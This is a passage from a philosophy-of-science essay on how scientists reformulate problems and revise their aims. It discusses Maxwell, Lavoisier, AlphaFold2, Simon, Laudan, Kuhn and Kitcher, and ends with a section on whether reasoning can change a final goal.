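Maxwell started from the work of Michael Faraday, who had measured the electric currents that magnets induce in a moving wire. Faraday described his results in terms of lines of magnetic force but had little success explaining them. Battleday and Gershman follow Nancy Nersessian's historical analysis of what Maxwell did next.

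The science of electricity was in some confusion, so Maxwell limited himself to Faraday's data on induction and lines of force. He described these mathematically as stresses in a medium, then looked for a mechanism that could produce them. Vortices fitted the magnetic phenomena well, but neighbouring vortices would rub against each other. This reminded Maxwell of the idle wheels that engineers put between gears, so he placed small rolling particles between the vortices.

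The particles turned out to be a good model of electric current, so Maxwell widened the domain to include currents. To do this he had to relax the model and let the particles travel through a conductor and turn without friction. Later he extended it to static electricity and to the polarisation of light.

In Maxwell's case the domain first shrank and then grew several times. He also changed the constraints, adding one against friction between vortices and dropping one that kept the particles in place. Throughout, he was looking for a model whose equations fitted the phenomena. AI Feynman can't make such changes, because it can't add a column to its table or alter its list of techniques. Maxwell himself invented one of those techniques, the analysis of units, to help with difficult problems.

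### Anfinsen and AlphaFold2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and its function depends on that shape. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen studied folding in ribonuclease, a protein from cattle. Its working shape needs four bonds between eight chemical groups, which can be paired in 105 ways. Anfinsen's team broke the bonds and let them form again in concentrated urea, which produced an inactive mixture of all the pairings. When the team put this mixture into conditions like those in a living cell, the protein returned to its normal form. From this and later experiments, Anfinsen concluded that the sequence of amino acids alone determines the shape, and that the folded protein is in its state of lowest free energy.

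This left biologists to explain the whole physical process by which a chain reaches its shape. A chain of N amino acids has roughly 8^N possible shapes, or about 2 × 10^90 for a chain of 100. AlphaFold2, a neural network, doesn't solve this problem. It predicts a protein's final shape from its sequence but doesn't show how the protein reaches that shape.

Predicting only a protein's final shape, and not how it folds, let scientists use new data. Similar sequences from other species are a clue to a protein's shape, because its amino acids tend to have evolved together, but they show little about how it folds. With these data, AlphaFold2 reduced the average error from 0.3 to 0.1 nanometres, making its predictions accurate enough for biologists to use. But because it has no model of folding, it does worse on proteins with few known relatives, such as antibodies, and on the effects of a new mutation.

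Battleday and Gershman credit this reformulation to AlphaFold2's designers, who perhaps deserve a little less credit, because the earlier figure of 0.3 nanometres shows that other people were already predicting final shapes. Whoever made the change deliberately relaxed the problem because good data and a powerful method were available for the easier version. The domain was still proteins, but the objective function no longer covered the folding process.

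### Discovery as ordinary problem solving

In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Herbert Simon (1987) argues that scientists use the same processes as chess players, architects and doctors making a diagnosis, so discovery doesn't need a theory of its own. Scientists mostly search, guided by rules of thumb, and they can search for a good problem or a good representation just as they search for a solution. In his view, insight is recognition, the familiar process of noticing something and recalling what one knows about it.

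His evidence came from detailed histories of discoveries and from programs that made the same discoveries from what he called essentially the same starting conditions. In *A Theory of Historical Discovery*, Zytkow and Simon (1986) claim that STAHL, the predecessor of STAHLp, did this. They conclude that the same kinds of reasoning account for both Lavoisier's oxygen theory and Joseph Black's work on mild alkali.

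In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) lists the features of a well-structured problem. There is a definite test for solutions, and the solver can represent every state it might consider, every move it might make and everything it might learn. It has an accurate model of how the world responds to its actions, and all of this takes a practical amount of computation. Hardly any real problem meets all these conditions. Even chess doesn't, because no player can calculate the best move. A chess program picks the move that scores best on an approximate measure, then has to revise its analysis when the opponent makes an unexpected move.

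Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. She begins with a rough idea of the client's needs and a budget, but no definite test for a good house. She recalls further requirements as she works on each part of the design. When she gets to the heating, for instance, she recalls that it should keep the house at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside. For a short time she has a well-structured problem, the heating system, and then she moves on to another. Simon proposes a machine that works the same way. One part solves the current problem, and another detects features of the situation and retrieves new goals, constraints and options from memory. Information from the outside world can also change the problem.

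Simon described something close to Battleday and Gershman's loop half a century before they did, but they disagree with him about whether retrieval and search are enough to drive it. Maxwell's idle wheels support Simon, since Maxwell solved a problem about vortices by remembering something about machines. Lavoisier's case is harder for Simon to explain. Lavoisier knew about air and weight, but the chemistry he had learned did not treat air as an ingredient, so he had no such idea to retrieve. Simon admits that a problem solver fits new information into the concepts it already has, and that this tends to preserve existing formulations of a problem.

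Simon also answers the objection that the real work lies in structuring a problem. He and his colleague Allen Newell argued that if this were so, a person given several similar tasks in a row would find only the first one a problem. This is a good answer to the claim that structuring is all of the work. But Simon goes on to concede that much of the effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them, which is all that Battleday and Gershman's argument requires.

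Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, objected that such programs start from representations that people coded by hand. One program they criticized was BACON, which Simon, Langley and their colleagues built to find quantitative laws in data. Given a table of the planets' distances and periods, BACON can find Kepler's law that the period varies as the 3/2 power of the distance. Kepler had many other kinds of data and had to work out that he should compare these two. Simon himself compared finding laws to making rabbit stew, where the first step is to catch the rabbit.

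Chalmers and colleagues reject the defense that a separate module could prepare BACON's tables. They argue that no such module could exist, because perceiving a situation can't be separated from thinking about it, even in principle. The case against the simulations doesn't need a claim that strong. STAHLp started from the point Lavoisier had reached after specifying the domain and the ingredients, so its success is evidence that the search for a theory is ordinary problem solving, but doesn't show whether the earlier steps are too.

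Simon and Deepak Kulkarni later built KEKADA, a program that simulates the biochemist Hans Krebs's research on urea. KEKADA goes somewhat further because when an experiment's result differs from its prediction, it makes the discrepancy its new problem. Simon adds that nobody had yet worked out what KEKADA would need to reproduce Simon's own discoveries, and he could not say where some of his most useful metaphors had come from.

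### Whether a new objective is a new goal

Battleday and Gershman write that creating a problem involves "Identification of the goal or objective function itself", as if a goal and an objective function were the same, but "goal" here could refer to any of the four levels. If the two were the same, every scientist who reformulates a problem would be changing her goal, and the claim that doing science requires the ability to question one's own goals would look very strong.

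Simon's chess player shows that a person can change her objective function without changing her final goal. She scores positions by an approximate measure, perhaps based on the number of pieces and control of the centre. If she finds that using this measure makes her lose games, she adopts a different one, but she still wants to win as much as before.

AlphaFold2 is an even plainer case. For most of its training, the objective function rewarded accurate shapes and let the network break physical constraints. For the last stage, the designers added two terms that penalised physically impossible shapes. They had scheduled this change to the objective function in advance, and they made it because their aim was to predict real proteins.

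A scientist's final goal can also change while the problem she is solving stays the same. A biologist might train a model to predict protein shapes because she wants to understand life, then lose interest in that and continue for the salary, without changing the model's objective function.

A scientist with a fixed utility function U can choose between objective functions by their likely results. If T(J) is the theory she would end up with by optimising the objective J, she should pick the J that gives the highest expected value of

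U(T(J)).

This is the same reasoning scientists use to choose a detector, applied to choosing a problem. It fits the protein case fairly well, because biologists wanted usable structures and the easier problem was much more likely to provide them. It also fits Maxwell, if we suppose that he always wanted to explain electricity and magnetism and narrowed the domain to do so.

The formula fits Lavoisier less well. To use it, he would have needed to assign a value in advance to a theory in which gases combine with metals and every reaction balances by weight, but he developed the concepts for stating such a theory only as he went along. It is reasonable to say that he always wanted to understand what happens to a heated metal and made this goal more specific as he learned more, and nothing in his case suggests that he gave up a final goal. But he could not have worked out from that goal alone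 that he should put air on the scales, or why a chemist who did so would understand more than one who didn't, so something else must have guided him in making the goal more specific.

### How scientists choose between problems

Suppose a chemist wants to work on the better of two problems. She needs a criterion for deciding which is better. If somebody has given her one, choosing a problem is just another optimisation problem, which is easy by Battleday and Gershman's definition. If nobody has, she must come up with a criterion herself, and to prefer it to the alternatives she needs a further criterion, and so on. Either the series stops at something she has not chosen, or it never stops and she cannot choose a problem.

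A fixed higher goal is one way to stop the regress, because a goal can guide choices without itself being chosen. The scientist wants to understand nature, never chose to want this, and judges every problem by how much solving it would help. This answer also suits a machine with a fixed utility function. But the goal is as vague for her as it was for the physicists choosing between detectors. She can make it more definite in many ways, and she again needs a way to choose among them.

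Battleday and Gershman appeal to taste. Social, aesthetic and practical considerations all enter when a scientist specifies a problem, and a good adviser teaches students which problems matter, which phenomena are interesting and which explanations count. A student who picks up her adviser's taste doesn't use a further criterion to select it, so for her the series of criteria stops there. Her adviser learned it from someone else. Battleday and Gershman locate the final judgement in lab meetings and conferences, where people with different tastes argue. This may be how it works, but it explains how scientists come to agree on a problem better than it explains why that problem is a good one.

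In Simon's account, people need even less of a criterion. They find new problems when something surprises them while they work on other ones, just as a person gathering wildflowers on a mountain may notice gold because shiny yellow things attract attention. He gives an example from 1935, when he was a student in Chicago and studied how Milwaukee divided its recreation budget between maintaining playgrounds and paying people to lead activities. Economics had taught him that the last dollar spent on each should do equal good. Nobody seemed to decide that way, and he couldn't see how they could, since no one could say how to weigh well-kept playgrounds against good leaders. So he began to ask how people make decisions when they can't define a utility function. He writes that he had worked on that problem for 52 years, and that it had led to all his later ones about puzzles, chess and scientific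 discovery.

The Milwaukee study came from a professor's research project. Simon doesn't pursue where the professor got the project, saying "one problem at a time". This is less evasive than it sounds. If every problem arises from an earlier one, that is no more troubling than the fact that everyone has parents. But this explains only where problems come from, not which of them deserve attention. Surprises are common, and a chemist who pursued every strange-coloured fume would get nowhere. Simon would probably reply that she doesn't need the best problem, only a good enough one. She would still need some sense of what is good enough, though perhaps not one she could state or defend.

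Criteria may also arise during the work, as they do for Simon's architect. She starts without a complete list of requirements, and the ones she thinks of depend on what she has already drawn. Simon notes that an architect who begins with the façade will produce a different kind of house from one who begins with the floor plan. If research is like this, there may be no fact at the outset about which problem a scientist would eventually judge best, because her judgement depends partly on the order in which she works. Lavoisier's demand for balanced weights looks like such a criterion. Chemists already knew the idea of conservation of mass but had treated it as an abstract principle, and it became a working test only once he was measuring air.

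A defender of fixed goals could answer that something fixed must determine which requirements come to the architect's mind. In Simon's machine, this is a set of rules, each of which retrieves certain information when certain features are present. But these rules can be fixed without being goals. A rule that retrieves "70 degrees" in response to "heating" doesn't represent an outcome for the machine to bring about, and many such rules together needn't form a single ranking of outcomes.

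The regress proves that a scientist, whether human or machine, can't choose all her criteria using criteria she has already chosen. It does not prove that she has a fixed final goal, because she can still question any one of her criteria. For example, a physicist can ask whether elegance is a good guide to which problems are worth solving by looking at how elegant problems have turned out. To judge that, she needs some view of what counts as turning out well, but she can question that view later, relying on something else.

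If designers fixed a machine's highest criterion, the machine could still do all this with all its other criteria. This limit would make it a worse scientist only if good research sometimes requires changing the highest criterion. Lavoisier's and Maxwell's work did not clearly require such a change. A change in what scientists accept as an explanation would be a more likely example.

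## How the aims and standards of a science change

Lavoisier and Maxwell changed which problems they worked on, and Lavoisier also changed his test for a good answer, but neither clearly changed what he wanted from science. The aims of a whole field can change. Many natural philosophers of the early eighteenth century wanted theories that mentioned only things people could observe. A hundred years later, most physicists accepted explanations of light that relied on waves and a medium no one could observe. In *Science and Values* (1984), the philosopher Larry Laudan argues that scientists can have good reasons for such changes.

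### Laudan's hierarchy and his network

Sankey (1996), in *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism*, explains that Laudan wanted to account for why scientists often disagree and why they often come to agree later. Philosophers who thought that all scientists share the same rules for choosing theories could easily explain the agreement, but not the disagreement. Philosophers who denied this, like Thomas Kuhn, had the opposite problem. Laudan thought both groups had wrongly assumed a hierarchy with factual claims at the bottom, methods in the middle and aims at the top.

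In this hierarchy, scientists settle a dispute by appealing to the level above. Suppose two doctors disagree about whether a drug works. If they trust the same kind of trial, they can run one. If they disagree about what kind of trial to trust, they can ask which kind better serves an aim they share, such as finding treatments that also work in other hospitals. But if one doctor only wants to know which treatments work and the other wants to know why they work, they have no higher level to appeal to. So the hierarchy cannot explain how scientists could settle a dispute about aims by reasoning.

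Laudan replaces the hierarchy with a "reticulated" model, a network in which each level can correct the others. For example, doctors used to run trials in which only the patients didn't know who was getting the drug. When they learned that a doctor's expectations can affect the results, they began keeping the doctors unaware as well. This factual discovery changed their method but not their aim. Scientists also have reason to change an aim if a theory implies that they can't achieve it, or if they find that no available method would achieve it.

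Laudan uses "aim" to mean a quality that scientists want their theories to have, such as truth, certainty or predictive power. Scientists can want such a quality for its own sake or as a means to something else, so a change in a science's aims does not show whether anyone has changed a final goal.

### Grounds for giving up an aim

Laudan gives two main grounds for rejecting an aim. One is that the aim is utopian, meaning that nobody can achieve it, or nobody can know that they have. It may be impossible to achieve. For example, nobody can be certain of a universal law if no number of observations can rule out an exception. It may be too vague for anyone to say what achieving it would involve, which Laudan thought was often true of simplicity and elegance. Or it may be clear, but scientists may have no way of telling when they have achieved it. Laudan thought the truth of deep theories was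 an aim of this kind.

*Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims* objects that it can be rational to pursue an impossible goal if one can get closer to it. A physicist who halves the error in her measurement of the electron's mass has made progress, even though nobody will ever measure it with no error at all. Whether an unattainable aim is useful depends on how it ranks the attainable outcomes. Suppose a scientist's utility function gives 1 to a certain theory and 0 to everything else. If no action could make a theory certain, all her actions have an expected utility of 0, so her aim gives her no reason to choose one over another. If her utility is instead 1 minus the error, reducing the error from 0.2 to 0.1 raises her utility from 0.8 to 0.9, so she has a reason to reduce it even though she will never reach 1.

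Laudan's criticism therefore works best against all-or-nothing aims. But a scientist who cares only about certainty still has no reason of her own to give it up, since her utility function also assigns 0 to every alternative. She has a reason only if she also wants something else, such as to know a little about nature rather than nothing. Most scientists who sought certainty presumably did want this. When they settled for probable theories, they were arguably specifying what kind of knowledge they wanted, given what they could get.

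The other ground for questioning an aim is that it conflicts with the theories and practice scientists accept. They may say they want one kind of theory while admiring and using another.

### The ban on unobservable things

Laudan's main example comes from the eighteenth century. Isaac Newton had said that he did not invent hypotheses, and many of his successors took this as a rule for all scientists. They held that scientists should draw theories from observation and experiment, and not speculate about things nobody could observe. They hoped this would make their theories certain, or nearly so.

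Yet they kept producing and using theories that broke the rule. Benjamin Franklin explained electricity by an invisible fluid, and held that a rubbed glass tube gains as much of it as the cloth loses. Herman Boerhaave explained heat by vibrations too small to see, and the Comte de Buffon explained living things by organic molecules. Phlogiston was also unobservable. *Changing Fortunes of the Method of Hypothesis*, a review of an earlier book by Laudan, dates the revival of open hypothesising to David Hartley, an English physician who explained sensation by tiny vibrations in the nerves, and Georges-Louis Le Sage, a physicist in Geneva.

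Le Sage's theory shows what the rule excluded. He supposed that tiny particles fly through space in every direction and strike every body equally from all sides. Two bodies shield each other from some of the particles, so each receives fewer blows on the side facing the other, and the remaining blows push them together. A body with cross-section A at a distance r blocks a fraction

A / 4πr²

of the particles that would otherwise reach a small body, so the push weakens with the square of the distance, as gravity does. Nobody could observe the particles, and critics could dismiss the theory for that reason alone.

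Hartley and Le Sage replied by defending the method of hypothesis. A scientist using this method supposes that something unobservable exists, works out what people would observe if it did, and checks whether they observe it. A theory that passes such tests is at best probable, so scientists who adopted the method had to give up both the ban and the aim of certainty. By the 1830s, leading writers on method such as John Herschel and William Whewell had accepted the use of hypotheses.

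The conflict between aim and practice gave natural philosophers a reason to change one of them, but it did not determine which. They could have kept the ban and given up the electrical fluid, as some critics of hypotheses wanted. A thief who believes in honesty has the same choice, and few people would advise him to give up honesty. The reason to drop the ban instead was that theories about unobservable things explained a good deal, and nobody had found equally good theories that complied with it.

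It is also unclear how many people changed their minds. *Science and Values* lists many theories but follows few individual careers closely. Hartley and Le Sage had an obvious interest in relaxing a rule that conflicted with their own theories, and both could have wanted to explain nature all along. Many who believed in the ban may have held that belief until they died.

### Worrall's objection

The philosopher John Worrall, reviewing Laudan's book in 1988, objected that the reticulated model "collapses into relativism". If no principles for judging theories stay fixed, he argued, we can say only that science has progressed by the standards we happen to have now. People with different standards could say it had declined, and neither side would be wrong. Worrall accepted that some standards could change, but he wanted a core of principles for evaluating theories to stay fixed.

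Laudan replied in *If It Ain't Broke, Don't Fix It* that whether standards change has nothing to do with relativism. A relativist can ask what justifies a standard even if scientists have always used it, and answering that they always have would be "laughably feeble". But if we can show why some methods are better than others, we can justify the current ones, however much they differ from those of three centuries ago.

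According to Sankey, Laudan proposed treating each methodological rule as a claim about means and ends. For example, Karl Popper told scientists to avoid ad hoc hypotheses, which are assumptions added only to save a theory from a failed prediction. In Laudan's version, scientists who want very risky theories ought to avoid such assumptions. Whether avoiding them leads to riskier theories is an empirical question, which historians can investigate using the record of past research.

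Worrall answered that any justification invites a demand for another, so one eventually has to stop arguing and assert some basic principles of rationality. Sankey agrees that this regress is again a problem for Laudan, but concludes that Laudan can respond satisfactorily. Popper's rule illustrates the difficulty. To learn anything from the record, historians must assume that a method that has served an aim well will probably continue to do so, and it is hard to see how they could test that assumption without using it. Laudan may therefore need a small fixed core of principles himself.

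But a science does not need as large a fixed core as Worrall's objection might suggest. Suppose that scientists begin with an aim A, a method M and a theory T. They replace T with a theory that is better by the standards of A and M. The new theory shows that M is unreliable, so they adopt a method that serves A better. The new theory and method then show that A is unattainable, so the scientists replace A too. By the end they have replaced all three, although at each step they changed only one and held the other two fixed.

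This does not quite answer Worrall, because someone can approve of each change without approving of the whole series. A scientist who accepted each change as it came might still wish at the end that she had stopped earlier, and a scientist from the beginning, shown only the final result, might see nothing good in it. Laudan's model shows how each change can be reasonable when scientists make it, but to show that the whole series is progress, he needs a standard that applies to both its beginning and its end.

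### Kuhn's five values

Kuhn provides a candidate for such a standard. Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, lists five characteristics of a good theory, while allowing that there are others:

- Accuracy: its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
- Consistency: it is compatible with itself and with other accepted theories.
- Scope: it explains more than the facts it was designed for.
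- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- Fruitfulness: it leads to the discovery of new phenomena, or of new connections between known ones.

Kuhn thought that these values give scientists a shared basis for choosing theories but rarely settle the choice. Copernicus's system, in which the Earth goes round the Sun, was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the time, which used a stationary Earth to explain how stones fall and how water pumps work. Copernicus's system was simpler only in that it needed one circle per planet, rather than two, to explain the general features of the planet's motion. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system.

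Even accuracy does not always settle which of two theories is better. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which chemists had scarcely attempted with the phlogiston theory. But the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble each other much more than their ores do, and the oxygen theory could not. Chemists choosing between the two had to decide which kind of accuracy mattered more.

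Some invented scores show how chemists could share their values and still disagree. Give the oxygen theory 9 out of 10 for weights and 3 for the resemblance of metals, and the phlogiston theory 2 and 8. If a chemist gives weights an importance w between 0 and 1, and gives the resemblance 1 − w, the totals are

oxygen: 9w + 3(1 − w)

phlogiston: 2w + 8(1 − w)

The totals are equal when w is 5/12, or about 0.42. A chemist with w = 0.6 prefers oxygen by 6.6 to 4.4, and a colleague with w = 0.3 prefers phlogiston by 6.2 to 4.8. If chemists then find a good explanation of the resemblance within the oxygen theory, raising the theory's score on that criterion from 3 to 7, the colleague prefers oxygen by 7.6 to 6.2. Everyone else whose w is above 1/8 also prefers oxygen, and the field has reached agreement without anyone changing their values.

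Scientists can also change how much weight they give each value, or what they mean by accuracy or simplicity. Kuhn thought his five values were permanent features of science only if they were left rather vague. They may be part of the unchanging core that Worrall wanted, but they are too vague to serve all the purposes he wanted it to serve.

Whether a new set of weights is a new final goal depends on what the values are for. *Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality* treats them as the goals of science, so a choice is rational if it accords with them. If so, the two chemists have slightly different goals, and neither need be mistaken. In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, the philosopher John Norton objects to the word "values" because it suggests that scientists choose such criteria freely. He regards them as means of getting closer to the truth. If he is right, at least one of the chemists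 is wrong about which theories tend to be true, and changing the weights, like changing a detector, changes only the means of seeking truth.

### Dogma and the iron rule

Laudan asks whether scientists can have good reasons to change the aims of their science, which is a separate question from how many of them have to consider those reasons. Kuhn argued in *The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research* (1963) that most scientists do better not to question the foundations of their field. They learn the field from textbooks that teach one approach through worked problems and hardly mention the alternatives. This training leaves them firmly committed to that approach, so they know which problems to work on and what a solution should look like.

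Rasner (2025), in *On anomalies and scientific revolutions*, asks how the strong adherence this education produces leaves room for criticism. Part of Kuhn's answer is that committed scientists are good at noticing when something has gone wrong, which can lead to discoveries. Vasso Kindi, in *Thomas Kuhn and why radicals need tradition*, describes Kuhn's view that dogmatic commitment to established norms drives the success of science. An anomaly is a departure from what is normal, as Kindi explains elsewhere, so only people who know the normal case in detail will recognise one. Davis's count of solar neutrinos puzzled physicists only because they had a detailed model of the Sun and trusted it.

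Commitment also makes scientists persist. If they gave up an approach at the first difficulty, they would never learn whether the approach could overcome it. Sometimes it can't, and someone has to propose another. Kuhn observed that the people who do this are usually very young or new to the field. That suggests another way for foundations to change, since a newcomer who never accepted the old standard only has to find it odd and does not have to question it.

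In *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), Michael Strevens argues that modern science depends on a narrower commitment, an "iron rule" that scientists must settle disputes by empirical tests and appeal only to empirical evidence in their official publications. A physicist may privately believe a theory because it is beautiful or because it reveals the mind of God, but she may not give either as an argument in a journal. Strevens considers the rule unreasonable in a way, because beauty might be a clue to the truth. But it helps science, because scientists who cannot win by any other argument put enormous effort into measurement. He mentions Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally, rivals who spent years processing vast numbers of animal brains to isolate a tiny amount of a hormone.

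If Strevens is right, scientists need to obey the iron rule but do not need to ask whether it is a good one. Their final goals do not matter much either, because someone who wants a prize and someone who wants to understand the brain will produce the same kind of evidence. The rule could also be the fixed core that Worrall was looking for. It is consistent with Laudan's example, since scientists can test a hypothesis about invisible particles by its visible consequences. On this account, the ban on hypotheses about unobservable things was an additional restriction that scientists could drop without changing the rule.

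However, the iron rule covers how scientists argue about an answer and gives little guidance on which questions are worth answering. A field could follow it perfectly while studying only trivial questions.

### Dividing the work

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher points out that what is best for a scientific community can differ from what looks best to each of its members. He imagines chemists who could look for the structure of an important molecule either by using X-rays or by building models. If X-rays are more promising, a chemist who wants the method most likely to work will choose them. If every chemist does this, nobody builds models, and the community has no other method under way if X-rays fail.

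In a small example with invented numbers, six chemists are available. If n of them use X-rays, that method succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ), so each additional chemist helps half as much as the one before. If n use models, the probability is 0.3 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ). The two methods succeed or fail independently.

| Chemists using X-rays | Chemists building models | Chance that at least one method succeeds |
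|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 59% |
| 5 | 1 | 64% |
| 4 | 2 | 66% |
| 3 | 3 | 65% |

The community does best with two chemists building models. Suppose that all six mainly want a prize, and that everyone using a method has an equal chance of being the one who makes it work. (This ignores the possibility that both methods succeed.) If all six use X-rays, each has about a 10% chance of the prize. A chemist who switches to models has a 15% chance. A second chemist would have an 11.3% chance if she also switched and 11.6% if she stayed with X-rays, so she stays. Their desire for the prize therefore moves the group from the worst division in the table to a better one, with one chemist building models, but not to the best.

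Kitcher concluded that motives that seem unworthy of a scientist can improve the division of labour. Chemists who cared only about the community's success could do better still, but they would have to agree on who should take the less promising method. Kuhn had suggested that scientists can also spread the risk by weighing the same values differently, since some will then work on a new theory while others keep improving the old one. *Kuhn's Risk-Spreading Argument and the Organization of Scientific Communities* (2012) calls this one of Kuhn's "profoundest arguments" and laments its neglect.

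### How a field can change its aim when no researcher does

Kitcher's chemists are all trying to find the same structure and differ only in their methods. But a field's aim can change even while every researcher keeps her original aim.

In a hypothetical field of 100 biologists who study proteins, 90 want to understand how a protein folds and would regard a prediction without an explanation as half a result. The other 10 want only to predict the final shape. Each biologist keeps the same aim for their whole career. Every five years, 18 from the first group and 2 from the second retire, and a ministry pays for 20 replacements. It has always hired the same number for each aim as retired, so the sizes of the two groups don't change.

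Then a new database makes predictions accurate enough to help in designing drugs. The ministry has always wanted new medicines, so it now offers 15 of every 20 posts to people who want to predict shapes. There are plenty of students of both kinds, and those who can't find a post take up other work. After k rounds of hiring, the number of biologists who want only to predict is

75 − 65 × 0.8ᵏ

| Years since the ministry changed its hiring | Want to explain folding | Want only to predict shapes |
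|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 5 | 77 | 23 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 |
| 15 | 58 | 42 |
| 20 | 52 | 48 |
| 25 | 46 | 54 |

If journals go by what most biologists in the field consider a success, their standard changes between the twentieth year and the twenty-fifth. By then a good prediction is a full result, and an account of folding that predicts nothing new may be hard to publish. What most people in the field want for its own sake has changed too, yet no biologist has revised or even questioned an aim. The ministry asked which research was most likely to lead to medicines, which is a question about means, and its own goal stayed the same.

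The example can fairly be described as replacement rather than revision, since "the field" is only a name for whoever works in it, but the same may be true of much of what historians call a change in the aims of science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change* contrasts the view that scientific change is the sum of individual rational decisions with views that explain it partly by its social context. Each view fits part of the example. Every decision is sensible for the person or body that makes it, but nobody decides that the field should care less about explanation, and the result depends on who controls the money.

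The field would have changed in the same way if the minister had moved the posts to help a nephew who sold computers. So the example does not show that a field can change its aims wisely without anyone asking whether the new ones are better. Laudan's kind of criticism could still make a difference, and a few critics might be enough if they had some influence over money, posts or journals. The example also depends on people in the field already having different aims. Ten biologists wanted to predict shapes before the database existed, and some students shared their aim.

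A science may therefore need its aims revised without needing every scientist to be able to revise them. Any of the biologists who wanted to explain folding could have had a distinguished career without asking whether explanation was worth pursuing. A researcher who made up the whole field by herself would be in a different position. If she accepted only explanations, no successor would take up prediction, so she would have to change her own aim or have started with a broader one. A hundred exact copies of her would have the same difficulty, because the field's aim would stay the same no matter which of them retired or who funded the replacements.

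## Whether reasoning can change a final goal

A researcher who was the only person in her field would sometimes have to change her own aim. If she wanted that aim for its own sake, many philosophers would say that she couldn't change it by reasoning. On their view, an illness or a religious conversion might leave her wanting something else, but no argument could show her that her old final goal had been a mistake.

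### The view that people can reason only about means

David Hume gave the best-known version of this view in the eighteenth century. In his example, a man says he exercises to stay healthy, and that he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he has no answer, because he doesn't hate it for the sake of anything else. Hume allowed that a desire can be unreasonable in a loose sense, when it depends on a false belief that something exists or that some means will work.

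Philosophers usually call goals "ends". Fehige's *Instrumentalism* (2001) defines instrumentalism as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends cannot. Bertrand Russell wrote that reason has "nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". Many readers find the same view in Aristotle, who said that a doctor deliberates about how to heal a patient, not whether to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* cites the philosopher Candace Vogler's observation that instrumentalism is the default view today.

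A student may want to understand the Sun for its own sake. According to Hume, she can use reason to learn that the Sun runs on nuclear fusion and that a neutrino detector would help her study it, but not that the Sun is worth understanding or that she ought to want a large house instead.

Bernard Williams defended a looser version of Hume's view in "Internal and External Reasons". Clarke, in *Varieties of Practical Reasoning*, says the essay has had a "decisive influence" on recent discussions. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if she could arrive at it by sound deliberation from what she already cares about. For Williams, if such deliberation could not lead the student to study medicine, she has no reason to study it, even if others tell her she does. But he counted more as deliberation than Hume did, including working out what would make an evening entertaining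 and imagining an outcome so vividly that one gains or loses a desire for it. On his view, the student's reasoning must therefore start from what she already cares about, but it could still end in a new final goal.

A follower of Hume can accept that people who think hard about their lives often end up with different goals. He can say that they found a new means to something they already wanted, or clarified a vague desire. If neither explanation fits, he can say that something caused them to want a new thing without giving them a reason to want it, as a blow to the head might.

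### Finding out what a goal amounts to

Suppose the student asks herself what understanding the Sun would involve. It might mean predicting sunspots, or knowing which reactions release the Sun's energy. She imagines a computer program that predicts sunspots perfectly, although nobody knows why it works. She realises that even with this program, she wouldn't feel that she understood the Sun. She concludes that she wants an explanation, and that predictions interest her only as a way of testing one.

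Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argues that Aristotle allows for this kind of thinking. He points out that something can contribute to an end either as a means to it or as part of it. A neutrino detector is a means to understanding the Sun, whereas knowing which reactions power the Sun is part of understanding it. On this reading, Aristotle thought that people deliberate about both, and that finding and specifying the end is partly an intellectual problem. He also thought that we wish for things because we think them good, rather than thinking them good because we wish for them. If Aristotle was right, the student could be mistaken about what is good in her goal as well as about how to achieve it.

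The title of Kolnai (1962), *Deliberation is of Ends*, contradicts the usual reading of Aristotle. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Kolnai and Williams both held that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. The question of which fluid captures the most solar neutrinos belongs to physics and chemistry, and a chemist with no interest in the Sun could answer it for the student. On this view, the student starts to reason practically only when she asks what she is trying to achieve.

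A Humean would reply that the student has merely clarified a vague desire. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, thinks that people can choose final goals rationally, but he agrees that they don't do it by clarifying a vague desire. Someone can deliberate about whether to run two miles without asking whether to exercise at all. Similarly, the student has never asked whether to try to understand the Sun.

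The reply assumes that her desire already contained the details and that she only had to notice them. This is plausible if she would react to the imagined program the same way every time. But after a week of failed forecasts, she might have thought perfect prediction was enough. In that case, her original desire didn't determine whether prediction was enough, and she has added something to it. Even then, she has not given up her final goal, because she still wants to understand the Sun.

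### Specifying a goal and revising it

Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, treats making a goal more definite as a form of reasoning in its own right. It differs both from deducing an action from a rule and from finding a means to an end. For the student, it might go like this:

1. She starts with the goal of understanding the Sun. Richardson points out that such goals need not be absolute, so hers doesn't commit her to doing everything that would increase her understanding.
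2. She finds that it conflicts with something else she wants. The best solar telescope is on a distant island, and her father is ill.
3. She considers more definite versions of the goal. She could try to explain sunspots using the telescope, or work out the Sun's reactions from neutrino counts at a laboratory near home.
4. She adopts the version that fits best with all her other goals, and pursues it for its own sake.

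The test of best fit comes from Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*. He adds there that a person's trained perception of her situation helps her notice which of her goals are at stake, and he extends the method to ultimate ends.

The difference between specifying a goal and revising it is easier to see with a list of outcomes.

| Outcome | Does it count as understanding the Sun? |
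|---|---|
| She learns which reactions power the Sun | Yes |
| She learns why sunspots come and go | Yes |
| She can predict sunspots but doesn't know why they occur | Unclear |
| She learns whether neutrinos have mass | No |

The student specifies her goal if she decides to aim only at the first outcome, or decides that the third doesn't count. If she starts to pursue the fourth for its own sake, she has revised her goals. Specifying a goal only removes outcomes or settles whether unclear ones count, so however many times she does it, her goal will never include an outcome that clearly didn't count when she started.

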